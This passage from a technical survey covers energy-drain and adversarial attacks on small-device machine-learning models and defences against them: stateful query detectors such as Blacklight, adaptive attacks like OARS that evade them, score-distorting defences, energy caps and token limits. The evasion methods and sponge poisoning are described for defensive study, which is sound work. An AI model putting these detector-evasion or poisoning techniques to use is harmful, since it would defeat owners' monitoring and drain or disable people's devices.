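An evasion search in front of someone else's camera could therefore drain the battery more by repeatedly waking the camera than through the choice of images. If each of 10,000 attempts woke the camera once, the search would use 10,000 joules, or 28% of the battery. The attacker could avoid this drain by searching on their own camera first.

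### Heat

A processor that runs continuously gets hot, and phones slow it down to avoid damage. In Wang and colleagues' test with the clean model, the newer phone drew about 9.3 watts during the first ten rounds and 6.3 watts after that, when each round took about a quarter longer. The older phone's power draw fell from 4.4 to 3.4 watts.

Throttling therefore limits how fast an attacker can drain the battery, but it also slows the device's answers, which helps an attacker who cares more about causing delay than about draining the battery. Throttling also makes short tests misleading, because multiplying the power drawn in the first few minutes by several hours overstates the drain.

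Heat doesn't always reduce power straight away. In *AgentStop*'s recording of a laptop running a coding agent, the graphics processor's power gradually rose along with the temperature.

Repeated charging also wears out a battery. Guégain and Coignion cite ratings of 500 to 1,000 full charges before a phone battery falls to 80% of its original capacity. An attack that caused one extra full discharge a day would use up 365 of those charges in a year, even if the owner always recharged in time.

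### Who can reach the sensor?

A calculation that allows ten queries a second means little if the attacker can't send them.

| Attacker | How they reach the device | What limits the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the door | Moves, or leaves something moving, in front of the camera | How often the motion sensor can wake the camera |
| Someone who leaves a light or speaker nearby | Adds a pattern to everything the sensor records | The device's own schedule, since the attacker adds no queries |
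| Someone within radio range | Sends messages that keep the receiver on | How soon the device goes back to sleep |
| Someone who messages a phone | Sends text that an app translates or summarises automatically | The app's limits and the owner's patience |

An attacker who sends messages to a phone can trigger the most energy-intensive queries but has little control over how many run. At one energy-intensive translation a minute, draining the Galaxy S9+ would take about 17 hours, and most owners would have charged it or blocked the sender by then. The attack would be nearly useless against an app that waits for the owner to press "translate".

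The person outside the door is in a better position because nobody has to press anything and the battery doesn't have to be full at the start. If the doorbell camera is down to 30%, waking it every second empties it in three hours, which is less than one night. The owner might get a low-battery warning and would certainly find a strange collection of pictures, but perhaps only after the burglary.

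The harm from an early battery failure depends on the device. Suppose a heart monitor worn on the skin should last 14 days and spends 30% of its power on inference. With *r* = 1.09, it lasts 13.6 days and the patient probably notices nothing. With *r* = 30, it stops after a day and a half and may miss the event the doctor wanted to record. An implant with a ten-year battery and the same share of inference would lose about three months at *r* = 1.09, and replacing it requires surgery. However, an attacker would find it much harder to reach the implant's sensor than to stand in front of a camera.

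For a drone, the extra energy use is probably a smaller worry than the delay. If the drone draws 100 watts in flight and its computer uses 5 of them, doubling the computer's power shortens a 20-minute flight by about a minute. But if its model takes twice as long to recognise a power line, the drone could hit the line and crash well before the battery runs out.

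## Can the model's owner detect or disrupt the search?

A model's owner can often spot a search among the incoming queries, because most attacks send many inputs that are nearly identical. HopSkipJump, for example, sends a hundred or more copies of one picture that differ only by faint noise, while ordinary customers mostly send different pictures. An owner who can't spot the search can still slow it down by giving less informative or misleading answers.

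The attacker can't easily avoid this similarity. The finished adversarial example has to be close to the original, so the search has to test points in a small region around it. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

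Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to spot a search in progress. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, keep a separate history for each customer:

1. A small neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers. Its training gives images that look alike similar lists.
2. The detector finds the *k* stored lists that are closest to the new one and averages their distances.
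3. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1. A query at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its three nearest neighbours has an average distance of 0.3, so it triggers an alarm. An unrelated picture might have distances of 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, which average 2.1, and pass.

Comparing pixel values directly would be simpler, but Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that attackers could escape detection by slightly rotating or shifting an image, which changes many pixels at once. The lists also take up less space than the pictures and reveal less about customers.

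After an alarm, the owner clears the query history and closes the account. They may wait for a random number of further queries first, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure the defence by how many alarms a search triggers before it succeeds.

The detector can't check anything until it has stored *k* queries. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out, the detector can raise at most one alarm for every *k* + 1 queries. If *k* is 50, a HopSkipJump search of 20,000 queries triggers at most 392 alarms. Replacing an account after each alarm would cost the attacker up to $39 at 10 cents per account. A Square Attack search of 73 queries triggers at most one alarm.

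Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that sending all their training images in random order would trigger an alarm on 0.1% of them. On a service that receives a million images a day, that rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, each of which might lead the service to close an honest customer's account. They accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers used query blinding, which disguises each query so that it looks ordinary but its answer still helps the search. The researchers report that the detector withstood these attacks, but they tested it only on the small images of CIFAR-10.

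### Blacklight's fingerprints

A detector that keeps a separate query history for each customer misses a search spread over many accounts. Blacklight, a detector by Li and colleagues, instead compares each query with those from all customers. Comparing pixel by pixel is too slow for this, since comparing one ImageNet picture with a million stored ones took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Blacklight therefore reduces each picture to a short fingerprint.

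Suppose an image has eight brightness values: 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 220, 90 and 48. Blacklight first quantises them, which removes small differences. Dividing by 50 and dropping the remainder gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0. Blacklight then computes a hash of every run of neighbouring values of a fixed length, here three. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run.

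| Run of values | 0 1 2 | 1 2 2 | 2 2 4 | 2 4 4 | 4 4 1 | 4 1 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 71 | 8 | 45 | 93 | 22 | 60 |

The fingerprint consists of the highest hashes. With three, it is 93, 71 and 60.

Now suppose the attacker brightens every value by 4. Only the last value, which rises from 48 to 52, quantises to a different number. The last run becomes 4 1 1, with a hash of, say, 37. The new fingerprint is 93, 71 and 45, so two of its three hashes match the original. If two matches are enough to raise an alarm, the detector catches the second query.

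Real fingerprints contain 50 hashes, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 runs of 20 values. The owner mixes a secret random number into every hash so that the attacker can't predict which runs will be in the fingerprint. By Li and colleagues' formula, if an alarm requires more than 25 matching hashes, two pictures that share 70% of their runs trigger it over 99% of the time. The probability falls to about 44% if they share 50% of their runs, and to about 0.1% if they share 30%.

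The table shows their results for handwritten digits.

| Attack | What it uses | Average queries before the first alarm | Share of queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 2 | 99.4% |
| NES, label-only version | labels | 2 | 98.9% |
| ECO | scores | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 6 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 19 | 61.6% |

If the attacker can continue from another account, the share of attack queries caught matters more than how soon the first one is caught. Li and colleagues considered closing accounts or sending misleading answers, but chose to reject every query that Blacklight catches. Rejecting queries does not require judging who owns which account, and an honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm.

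When detected queries were rejected, none of the attacks succeeded. When Li and colleagues tested Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector against the same kind of persistent attacker, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded, because the detector caught fewer than 2% of the queries. This is consistent with its limit of one alarm per *k* + 1 queries, which is just under 2% when *k* = 50.

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against hypothetical attackers who could estimate the gradient perfectly and so needed very few queries. Blacklight detected all the attacks of one type and 81% of another. Li, Shan and colleagues extended the method to text classifiers in the 2022 version of *Blacklight*.

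### Extra accounts, filler and honest lookalikes

If the detector keeps a separate history for each customer, an attacker can stop using each account before the detector starts checking it. With *k* at 50, a search of 20,000 queries would need 400 accounts, only slightly more than the 392 accounts the attacker would lose by ignoring the detector. Such a detector works much like a limit of 50 similar queries per account.

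The attacker could also hide the search among harmless pictures. If the history holds a customer's last 1,000 queries, the attacker would have to send at least 19 harmless pictures for every search query to keep fewer than 50 similar queries in it. The 20,000 queries would become at least 400,000, or $600 at $1.50 per thousand, but the attacker might need only one account.

Neither trick works as well against Blacklight, which covers all accounts and needs only one earlier match. Its weakness is that the owner has to clear its record of past queries from time to time, for example once a day. With daily resets, an attacker who got one useful answer before each reset would need 73 days for Square Attack's 73 queries and about 55 years for HopSkipJump's 20,000.

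Honest customers who send similar pictures are a bigger problem. A doorbell camera that uses a cloud service may send hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same porch. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured how often such pictures cause false alarms. They built 100 sequences of 50 images for each kind of sequence in the table below, which gives the number that triggered an alarm with ImageNet-sized images.

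| Sequence | Blacklight, recommended settings | Blacklight, retuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from an attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its recommended settings, Blacklight would flag nearly every camera pointed at a quiet street as an attacker. Lee and colleagues removed the false alarms by changing the settings, but Blacklight then missed more than half of the attacks.

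### Attackers who know about the detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) presents an adaptive attack called OARS. It uses the detector's reactions to learn how different two queries must be to avoid an alarm, then adjusts an existing attack, such as HopSkipJump, to keep its queries that different.

Lee and colleagues reran OARS against Blacklight with 20 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 50,000 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of the pictures and the Boundary Attack on 55%. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. The successful HopSkipJump attacks took about 23,000 queries on average, compared with 20,000 to 24,000 against a model with no defence, so Blacklight added almost nothing to the number of queries they needed. However, it stopped the other 65% of HopSkipJump attacks, and the adversarial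 examples had to be noisier.

Lee and colleagues also found an easier way past Blacklight that needed hardly any queries to learn about the detector. They added a sparse pattern of pixel changes that altered most of the fingerprint but little of the picture. Another attack, f-mixup, was proposed as a way to evade Blacklight, but Blacklight still caught 87% to 91% of its queries in Lee and colleagues' tests.

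An owner can respond by lowering the similarity threshold for flagging queries as suspicious, but this also flags more legitimate queries. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check based on how the model's scores change over time. An attack's scores tend to drift because it uses each answer to choose later queries, while the scores for pictures of a quiet porch mostly vary at random.

Suppose five similar queries get scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 for "person". The correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.4, where zero means no relation. The same scores in the order 0.90, 0.95, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 have a correlation of zero. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to combine the correlations between scores one step apart, two steps apart and so on. It raises an alarm if correlations as strong as those it finds would appear by chance less than 2.5%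 of the time.

The first stage, which finds similar queries, rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does, so attackers need larger changes to escape detection. Unlike Blacklight, it also makes some of the rounding random, so attackers find it harder to learn how large those changes must be. In tests with OARS, no attack got past this stage within 50,000 queries.

That result is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues tested only the first stage against OARS. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores, for example by reordering queries. Scores from legitimate queries can also drift, as they might when a visitor slowly approaches the camera. None of the 100 sequences of camera stills caused a false alarm, but they came from only a few scenes.

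The detector also reacts too slowly to stop the fastest searches. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it checks the scores, and on ImageNet it detected attacks after about 45 queries on average. At least half of Square Attack's successful searches against an undefended ResNet-50 take 11 queries or fewer.

In a separate test that mixed attack queries with honest ones, Lee and colleagues report a false positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight. However, they define this rate in two ways: as the share of honest queries that cause an alarm, and as the share of alarms that come from honest queries. Under the first definition, a service with a million honest queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day. Under the second, the rate depends on how common attacks are, and they were far more common in the test than they would be on most services.

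On a server processor, the detector used modest computing resources, taking about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet picture and up to about 25 megabytes of memory.

Fu and colleagues mention two other detectors from 2025 that rely on past queries. Query provenance analysis, as its name suggests, traces how queries derive from earlier ones, and its designers call it robust. Query-update analysis looks at the changes from one query to the next. Both follow the same reasoning as Lee and colleagues' second stage, that an attacker can make individual queries look different but still has to base each one on earlier answers.

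### Labels, rounding and noise

Owners can also disrupt a search without detecting it. The simplest way is to return only a label, which often raises the number of queries from dozens to thousands, although RayS needs only a few hundred against ResNet-50.

Honest customers lose useful information when a service hides its scores. For example, a shop might want to check by hand every picture that scores below 0.9. Panebianco and colleagues note that image services often return the scores of the top few classes. An owner who returns only labels can still use the scores internally, and so can still run Lee and colleagues' detector.

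A customer who sees a score rounded to 0.9 can't tell whether it was 0.86 or 0.94, but still knows that the model was fairly confident. Lee and colleagues call shortening the scores an easy defence against score-based attacks, but don't measure its effect at any query budget. But rounding never reverses the order of two scores, so an attacker can often overcome it with larger probes, as in the toy model, or by switching to a label-only attack.

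A method called RND disrupts the search by adding a little random noise to each image before the model classifies it, which can make a bad candidate look better than a good one. Fu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the model originally classified correctly, giving Square Attack 2,500 queries per picture and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05. Under attack, WideResNet-50, a convolutional network, correctly classified 1.6% of the pictures without a defence and 53.3% with the stronger of two noise levels.

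The noise also affects honest customers. Without an attack, the model misclassified 4.2% of the pictures it had previously got right. An attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. Sending it four times halves the random error, but it also quadruples the number of queries and gives a stateful detector identical images to find.

### The Dashed Line Defense

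Some defences change the scores after the model has chosen a label, so the label stays the same. One version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the margin between the top two raw scores, which can be larger than 1. It divides the possible margins into intervals 6 units long and reverses the order within each. If the true margin falls from 4 to 2, the reported margin rises from 2 to 4, so an attacker who tries to lower the reported margin raises the true one instead.

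Attackers can defeat AAA by trying to raise the reported margin rather than lower it. A later version mixes rising and falling stretches, but Fu and colleagues showed that an attacker can reverse direction whenever the search gets stuck.

Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) cuts each interval into many narrow strips. As the true margin rises, the reported margin rises in half of the strips and falls in the other half. The table applies their formula and settings to a search that starts at a true margin of 4.9.

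| True margin | Reported margin | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5.23 | starts here |
| 4.7 | 0.39 | keeps the change, which looks like a huge improvement |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | rejects the change |
| 4.0 | 0.60 | rejects the change |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | rejects the change, although the label is about to flip |

After the second query, every smaller margin in the interval looks worse to the attacker than 0.39. The attacker can then make progress only with a single change large enough to push the true margin below zero.

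Fu and colleagues tested the standard Square Attack and three adaptive versions. One reversed direction when it got stuck, and the other two sometimes accepted candidates that seemed worse. The table gives the share of pictures that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after up to 2,500 queries per picture.

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most successful of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
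| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| RND, stronger noise | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, reversed intervals | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, mixed version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

DLD performed best in the worst case, but the attacker still succeeded on 39% of the pictures. Its advantage over plain noise was only about 8 percentage points. On MaxViT-T, a newer network, DLD left 81.4% of the pictures correctly classified in its worst case, compared with 73.0% for the stronger noise and 15.1% without a defence.

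These results are much weaker than the theory suggests. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the standard attack's chance of success against a close variant of DLD that chooses between the rising and falling lines at random. The limit is about 0.05% if each step changes the true margin by less than 0.5, but in the experiment the standard attack succeeded on 27.7% of pictures. The proof assumes that every picture starts with a margin of at least 6 and that the search moves in small steps, and real pictures and attacks often don't meet these conditions.

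Fu and colleagues advise against using the random variant because an attacker can repeat a query until two different margins appear, and then knows which is which. (They put the average at five queries when both lines are equally likely, but waiting to see both sides of a fair coin takes three tosses.)

The recommended version has a similar weakness that none of the four attacks exploits. With the settings above, the falling line always produces reported margins in the lowest 30% of an interval, and the rising line always produces margins above that. Someone who knows the interval length and this percentage can calculate the true margin from the reported one. For example, a reported margin of 0.39 can only come from a true margin of 4.7. DLD therefore depends on keeping both numbers secret. Fu and colleagues did not test how easily an attacker could estimate them.

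DLD also makes the scores much less useful to honest customers. In a two-class model, a raw margin of 5.9 corresponds to 99.7% confidence, but DLD reports the margin as 0.03, or about 51% confidence. The label is still right, but a customer who checks uncertain pictures by hand would have to check this one too. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that longer intervals give more protection but distort the scores more. DLD has no effect on attacks that use only labels, so an owner whose customers don't need scores may as well return only labels.

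### What detection is worth

Stateful detection makes a search more expensive, even if it can't prevent one. In Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula, only queries that the model classifies as forbidden carry a penalty. A similarity detector can also penalise queries that the model classifies as harmless, which removes much of the benefit of stealthy attacks. Stealthy HopSkipJump makes 1.1 million of these harmless queries, many of them tiny steps along the same line. If the detector raised one alarm per 51 queries and each alarm cost the attacker an account, the attacker could lose more than 21,000 accounts, or $2,100 at 10 cents each. With ordinary HopSkipJump, which makes about 1,750 queries, the attacker would lose at most 34 accounts, or $3.40.

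Whether this deters attackers still depends on the price per account. If accounts cost $10 each, the ordinary search costs up to $340, which may be more than the attack is worth. Detection protects less against an efficient search that ends after a few dozen queries, unless the detector reacts as quickly as Blacklight.

Stateful detectors can examine only the queries that reach the model's owner. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their method can't detect attacks prepared entirely on another model. If the attacker runs the search on their own copy of the doorbell camera, the victim's camera receives a single unusual image and has no similar ones to compare it with.

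An owner would have to recognise that image on its own. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this by recording which parts of a network respond to an input and how strongly they are connected. A second network then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. On CIFAR-10, it was over 96% accurate on each of six attacks when trained on examples of the same attack. However, these attacks could change each value by up to 76 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than the 8 steps common in other tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would catch a subtler image.

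## Which protections can a small device afford?

A server can take a few milliseconds to check each image without anyone noticing, but on a phone or sensor the same check uses the battery it is meant to protect. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) therefore argues that a defence against energy drain must use less energy than the attack would.

Suppose a check uses energy *d* on every query, and an attacker's sponge examples add energy *e* to a share *q* of the queries. Even a check that catches every sponge example saves energy overall only if *d* is less than *q* × *e*. If each sponge example adds 10 millijoules and one query in 1,000 is a sponge example, the attack adds an average of 0.01 millijoules per query. A check that uses 0.1 millijoules per query would then use ten times as much energy as it saved. If one query in ten were a sponge example, the same check would save an average of 1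 millijoule per query, ten times what it uses.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds nothing to the energy per query, because the maker does all the extra work before selling the device, but it makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where every adversarially trained model was compared with an ordinary model of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The adversarially trained models still classified 46.7% of images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by 4 brightness steps.

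Many of those models are far too large for a sensor. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tests networks small enough for microcontrollers, with parameters stored as 8-bit numbers.

| Task | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Is there a person in the picture? | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| Images from a coffee dataset | 97.0% | 96.0% |

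The error rate more than doubled for the person detector, which does the task a doorbell camera needs. A camera that wakes seven times a day would make about eleven mistakes a week instead of four, whether or not anyone attacks it.

Adversarial training also moved the decision boundary much further from the inputs. For the person detector, the average L2 distance to the boundary rose from 0.22 to as much as 2.88. Spread evenly over the image, those distances equal about a third of a brightness step per pixel value and about four steps. The benefit remained after conversion to 8 bits, but adversarial examples crafted on a full-precision version still transferred. One such attack reduced the defended person detector's accuracy to 17.2%. That attack searches for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, so it may have succeeded by making larger changes.

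### Does 8-bit storage protect the model for free?

Small devices already quantise their models to save energy, so any protection from quantisation would add no overhead. Costa and Pinto's results initially look encouraging. Under Square Attack, the full-precision CIFAR-10 model gave correct answers 6.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the 8-bit model.

However, when Costa and Pinto crafted the examples on the full-precision model and sent them to the 8-bit one, the 8-bit model's accuracy fell to 29.9%. The label-only Boundary Attack, run directly on the 8-bit model, cut its accuracy to 6.5%, though it made larger changes to the inputs. Quantisation had mainly made the score-based search harder, because rounding often hides the effect of a small change to the input. On the 8-bit model, 88% of the estimated slopes were zero, compared with 70% at full precision.

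An attacker who owns the device can avoid this problem by training a surrogate model. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates with 50,000 label-only queries, which they calculated would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three common microcontrollers. Changes of up to 8 brightness steps then cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The person detector's accuracy fell less, from 86.1% to 73.4%.

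*AERIAL* (2026) found that quantisation gave almost no protection to models that interpret brain signals. Under a gradient attack, one model was right 22.6% of the time with simulated 8-bit arithmetic and 22.8% at full precision. A maker should therefore use quantisation to save energy, not as a defence.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. Unlike adversarial training, it can guarantee that no change within a certain distance will alter the answer:

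guaranteed L2 distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

The device has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. If it uses 100 copies and they all agree, *p* is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the guarantee covers an L2 distance of 1.5σ. That distance is 0.375 when σ is 0.25 and pixel values range from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over a 96 by 96 pixel colour image, each colour value changes by only about half a brightness step.

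This guarantee takes a lot of energy. If running the model once uses 1 millijoule, 100 copies use 0.1 joules. If the coin-cell sensor makes one decision a minute on top of its background power of 0.1 milliwatts, smoothing cuts its battery life from 241 days to 16, even with no attacker. Smoothing also multiplies the energy used by every query an attacker sends.

A device could reserve smoothing for rare decisions, such as unlocking a door. If one decision in 100 used it, the average energy per decision would only double. But if the device smooths whenever the model is unsure, an attacker can trigger smoothing, and the extra energy use, by sending inputs near the decision boundary.

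### Keeping fingerprints on the device

A stateful detector such as Blacklight needs memory as well as energy. If the device shortens each of the 50 hashes in a fingerprint to 4 bytes, a fingerprint takes 200 bytes. At one query a minute, the fingerprints add up to 288 kilobytes a day, more than the working memory of many microcontrollers.

The energy needed to fingerprint a picture depends on the type of hash. A CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,053 hashes. Suppose a cryptographic hash takes 2,000 processor cycles on a chip that runs 100 million cycles a second and draws 110 milliwatts. The fingerprint then takes 61 milliseconds and 6.7 millijoules, more than the 5.1 millijoules that the optimised two-word speech model uses. A simpler hash that takes 20 cycles would need only 0.07 millijoules, but an attacker might find it easier to predict.

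Such a detector could be useful against an energy attack that keeps sending the same few sponge examples. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) expect stateful defences to catch this kind of attack. The detector suits a phone that receives text much better than a camera pointed at a quiet porch, where nearly every legitimate image resembles the last.

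### Limiting the energy of one query

Shumailov and colleagues propose a simpler defence against sponge examples. Before selling the device, the maker measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs take and sets a cut-off above that. If an input reaches the cut-off, the device stops processing it and returns an error.

If inference normally accounts for 30% of a device's power use and every input is a sponge example that takes as much energy to process as those in the German translation test, the battery lasts 11% as long as usual. Stopping each inference once it has used three times the usual energy raises this to 62%. The attacker can still waste energy up to that limit, and honest users lose any translation that needs more.

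A cut-off based on ordinary inputs limits the damage but doesn't show how bad the worst input could be. For image networks, Shumailov and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the share of values inside the network that can be non-zero. They worked out the range each value could take for any image, then counted those that would always be zero. In MobileNet-v2, at most 99.6% of the values can be non-zero, compared with 87.3% for ordinary photographs. A camera maker might as well plan for a chip that can skip nothing, since the difference is small.

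For models whose workload varies more, a limit's effect depends on where it is applied. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on the work entering an expensive step from limits on the results leaving it. Suppose an attacker makes an object detector propose 2,000 boxes that don't overlap. If the detector keeps only the 100 most confident boxes before comparing them, it makes 4,950 comparisons. If it compares all 2,000 and then returns the best 100, it makes 1,999,000.

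In tests that Gu and colleagues discuss, a popular detector under attack reported between 152 and 300 boxes when its limit was 300 objects, and between 6 and 8 when the limit was lowered to 10. The detector applied the limit after comparing the boxes, so the result doesn't show that it did any less work. A limit of 10 would also discard real people and cars in a busy street.

Limiting a language model's output tokens limits the energy it uses to write a reply. At the 0.25 joules per token calculated earlier for a small model on an iPhone, a limit of 100 tokens caps that energy at 25 joules, while a limit of 600 allows 150. Many existing limits are far too high. In one study, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, many times the length of a typical translation. The device also needs a limit on prompt length, because reading the prompt uses energy too.

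A token limit applies whether or not an attack is detected, but it also cuts off long answers to legitimate prompts. Asking the model to be brief doesn't enforce a limit, because the output may still be long. Detecting suspicious prompts isn't a good substitute either. Gu and colleagues report that one attack on reasoning models got past three detectors at least 98% of the time.

For devices that must answer on time, a formula helps to set the limit. If one step normally takes a share *f* of the total processing time *T*, the device misses a deadline *D* when that step takes more than 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f* times as long as usual. With a normal processing time of 50 milliseconds, a deadline of 100 milliseconds and a share of 30%, the step can take up to about 4.3 times as long. This assumes that the steps run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them.

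TrackShield applies limits of this kind to software that follows objects from one video frame to the next. On a small computer made for robots, an attack raised the tracking time to 140 milliseconds per frame. Limiting the number of objects that enter each matching step reduced this to 12.6 milliseconds. Together with measures that removed suspected false objects, the limits cut the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7% and added about 1 millisecond per frame.

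TrackShield's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the limits. With a different tracker, the attack made an earlier, unprotected step take 10.85 seconds. Each compute-heavy step therefore needs its own limit, and the device also needs a limit on the total.

### Checks before the large model runs

A low-power check can save energy by running the large model only when needed. Suppose a swinging bag triggers the doorbell camera every ten seconds. If the large model runs each time, the battery lasts 4.1 days. If a small model with a low-power image sensor first checks for a person, using 10 millijoules per check, and misclassifies the bag as a person 5% of the time, the battery lasts about 60 days. But a cardboard cutout of a person may pass the check every time, so an attacker who replaces the bag with one could reduce battery life to 4.1 days again.

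*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked a similar check. In the systems it studied, a small model on the device handles an input when its confidence is high, and otherwise the device sends the input to a larger model in the cloud. Slight changes to an image lower the small model's confidence, so the device sends inputs it would normally handle itself. On a battery-powered device, sending them could use more energy than the inference, since the coin-cell sensor uses about ten times as much energy to send a message as to run its model.

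Cleaning up an image before the model processes it doesn't reliably help. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, attackers who adapted to the defence defeated all twelve simple filters, including JPEG compression, that researchers placed in front of such a system.

Remote requests are easier to control, because the device can authenticate the sender. The sender uses a secret key shared with the device to attach a short code to each message, and the device checks the code before it runs the model. If the check takes 20,000 cycles on the chip described above, rejecting a message uses 0.022 millijoules, less than 1% of the energy for an inference. Checking a public-key signature might take 5 million cycles and 5.5 millijoules, about as much energy as running the model. The radio still uses energy to receive each rejected message, so authentication does not stop a denial-of-sleep attack.

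Authentication also makes it possible to give each caller a separate energy allowance. Separate allowances are less useful for unknown callers, because one attacker can pretend to be many of them. *GateDrain* tested an optional limit shared by all unauthenticated requests to its cloud service. During a flood of requests from fake callers, the limit cut the delay for the slowest 1% of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it raised the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that the service rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

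None of this works for a physical sensor, because light and sound carry no secret key. The device can authenticate the connection between its camera and its processor. That would stop the kind of attacker Huckelberry and colleagues consider, who bypasses the lens and feeds digital signals straight into the chip. It would not stop an attack that uses a printed pattern held in front of the lens, because the camera would send a genuine image of the pattern.

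### Does pruning help against inputs?

Pruning removes the least important parameters or neurons from a trained model, usually to make it smaller. Hasan and colleagues tested whether it also undoes sponge poisoning in models for wearables by pruning between 10% and 50% of the weights or neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and delay with little loss of accuracy, and removing individual weights worked better. Gu, Gao and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in energy overhead from about 4 times to 1.3 times. However, the pruning tests ran on the same desktop computer as the poisoning tests, so they are weak evidence of how pruning would affect a real wearable's battery.

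The experiment doesn't test attacks that rely only on inputs, because the attacker tampered with the training and had no access afterwards. Pruning also reduced the energy used by untampered models, so it probably reduces the energy needed to process sponge examples too. However, it doesn't limit the number of tokens a language model generates. If pruning cuts the energy per token by 20% but an attacker can still make the output 30 times longer, the reply takes 24 times as much energy as an ordinary one did before pruning.

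A device maker that buys a trained model can't rely on an energy limit to detect poisoning, because Cinà and colleagues showed that an attacker can tune the poisoning to keep energy use below a stated maximum. Comparing the model with a clean one of the same design would be a better test.

### A daily allowance of 20 joules

A device can also limit its total energy use, regardless of who sends the queries. If the coin-cell sensor may use 20 joules a day for inference and each query takes 1 millijoule, it can answer 20,000 queries a day. After that it has to refuse queries, switch to a method that uses less energy, or sleep.

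An attacker sending ten queries a second would empty an unprotected cell in 2.8 days. With the allowance, the cell lasts at least 85 days if refusing a query uses no energy. If waking the chip for each refusal takes 0.01 millijoules, the cell lasts about 65 days.

The allowance has to be set in joules rather than queries, because 20,000 sponge examples at 30 millijoules each would use 600 joules and empty the cell in four days. With a limit in joules, the device stops after 667 sponge examples.

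A daily query limit may make the device easier to disable, though. An attacker sending ten queries a second would use up the day's allowance in 33 minutes, and a device that then refuses every query is useless for more than 23 hours. A burglar could use up the allowance in the afternoon and come back at night, while the device is still refusing queries.

An hourly allowance of 833 queries makes the attacker return more often. An attack uses up the allowance in 83 seconds, but the device recovers at the start of the next hour. An hourly allowance also cuts off legitimate bursts of activity sooner.

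The device could instead add one query to its allowance every 4.3 seconds. If it runs those queries on a timer, rather than when something triggers the sensor, an attacker can't use them up. A camera that takes a picture every 4.3 seconds will still capture anyone who stays in view for longer than that. The owner can also reserve part of the allowance for authenticated requests.

### What should happen when the allowance runs out?

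The safest response depends on what happens when the device gives no answer. Shumailov and colleagues mention draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. Stopping is not safe for every device, as the table shows.

| Device | Dangerous response | Safer response | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
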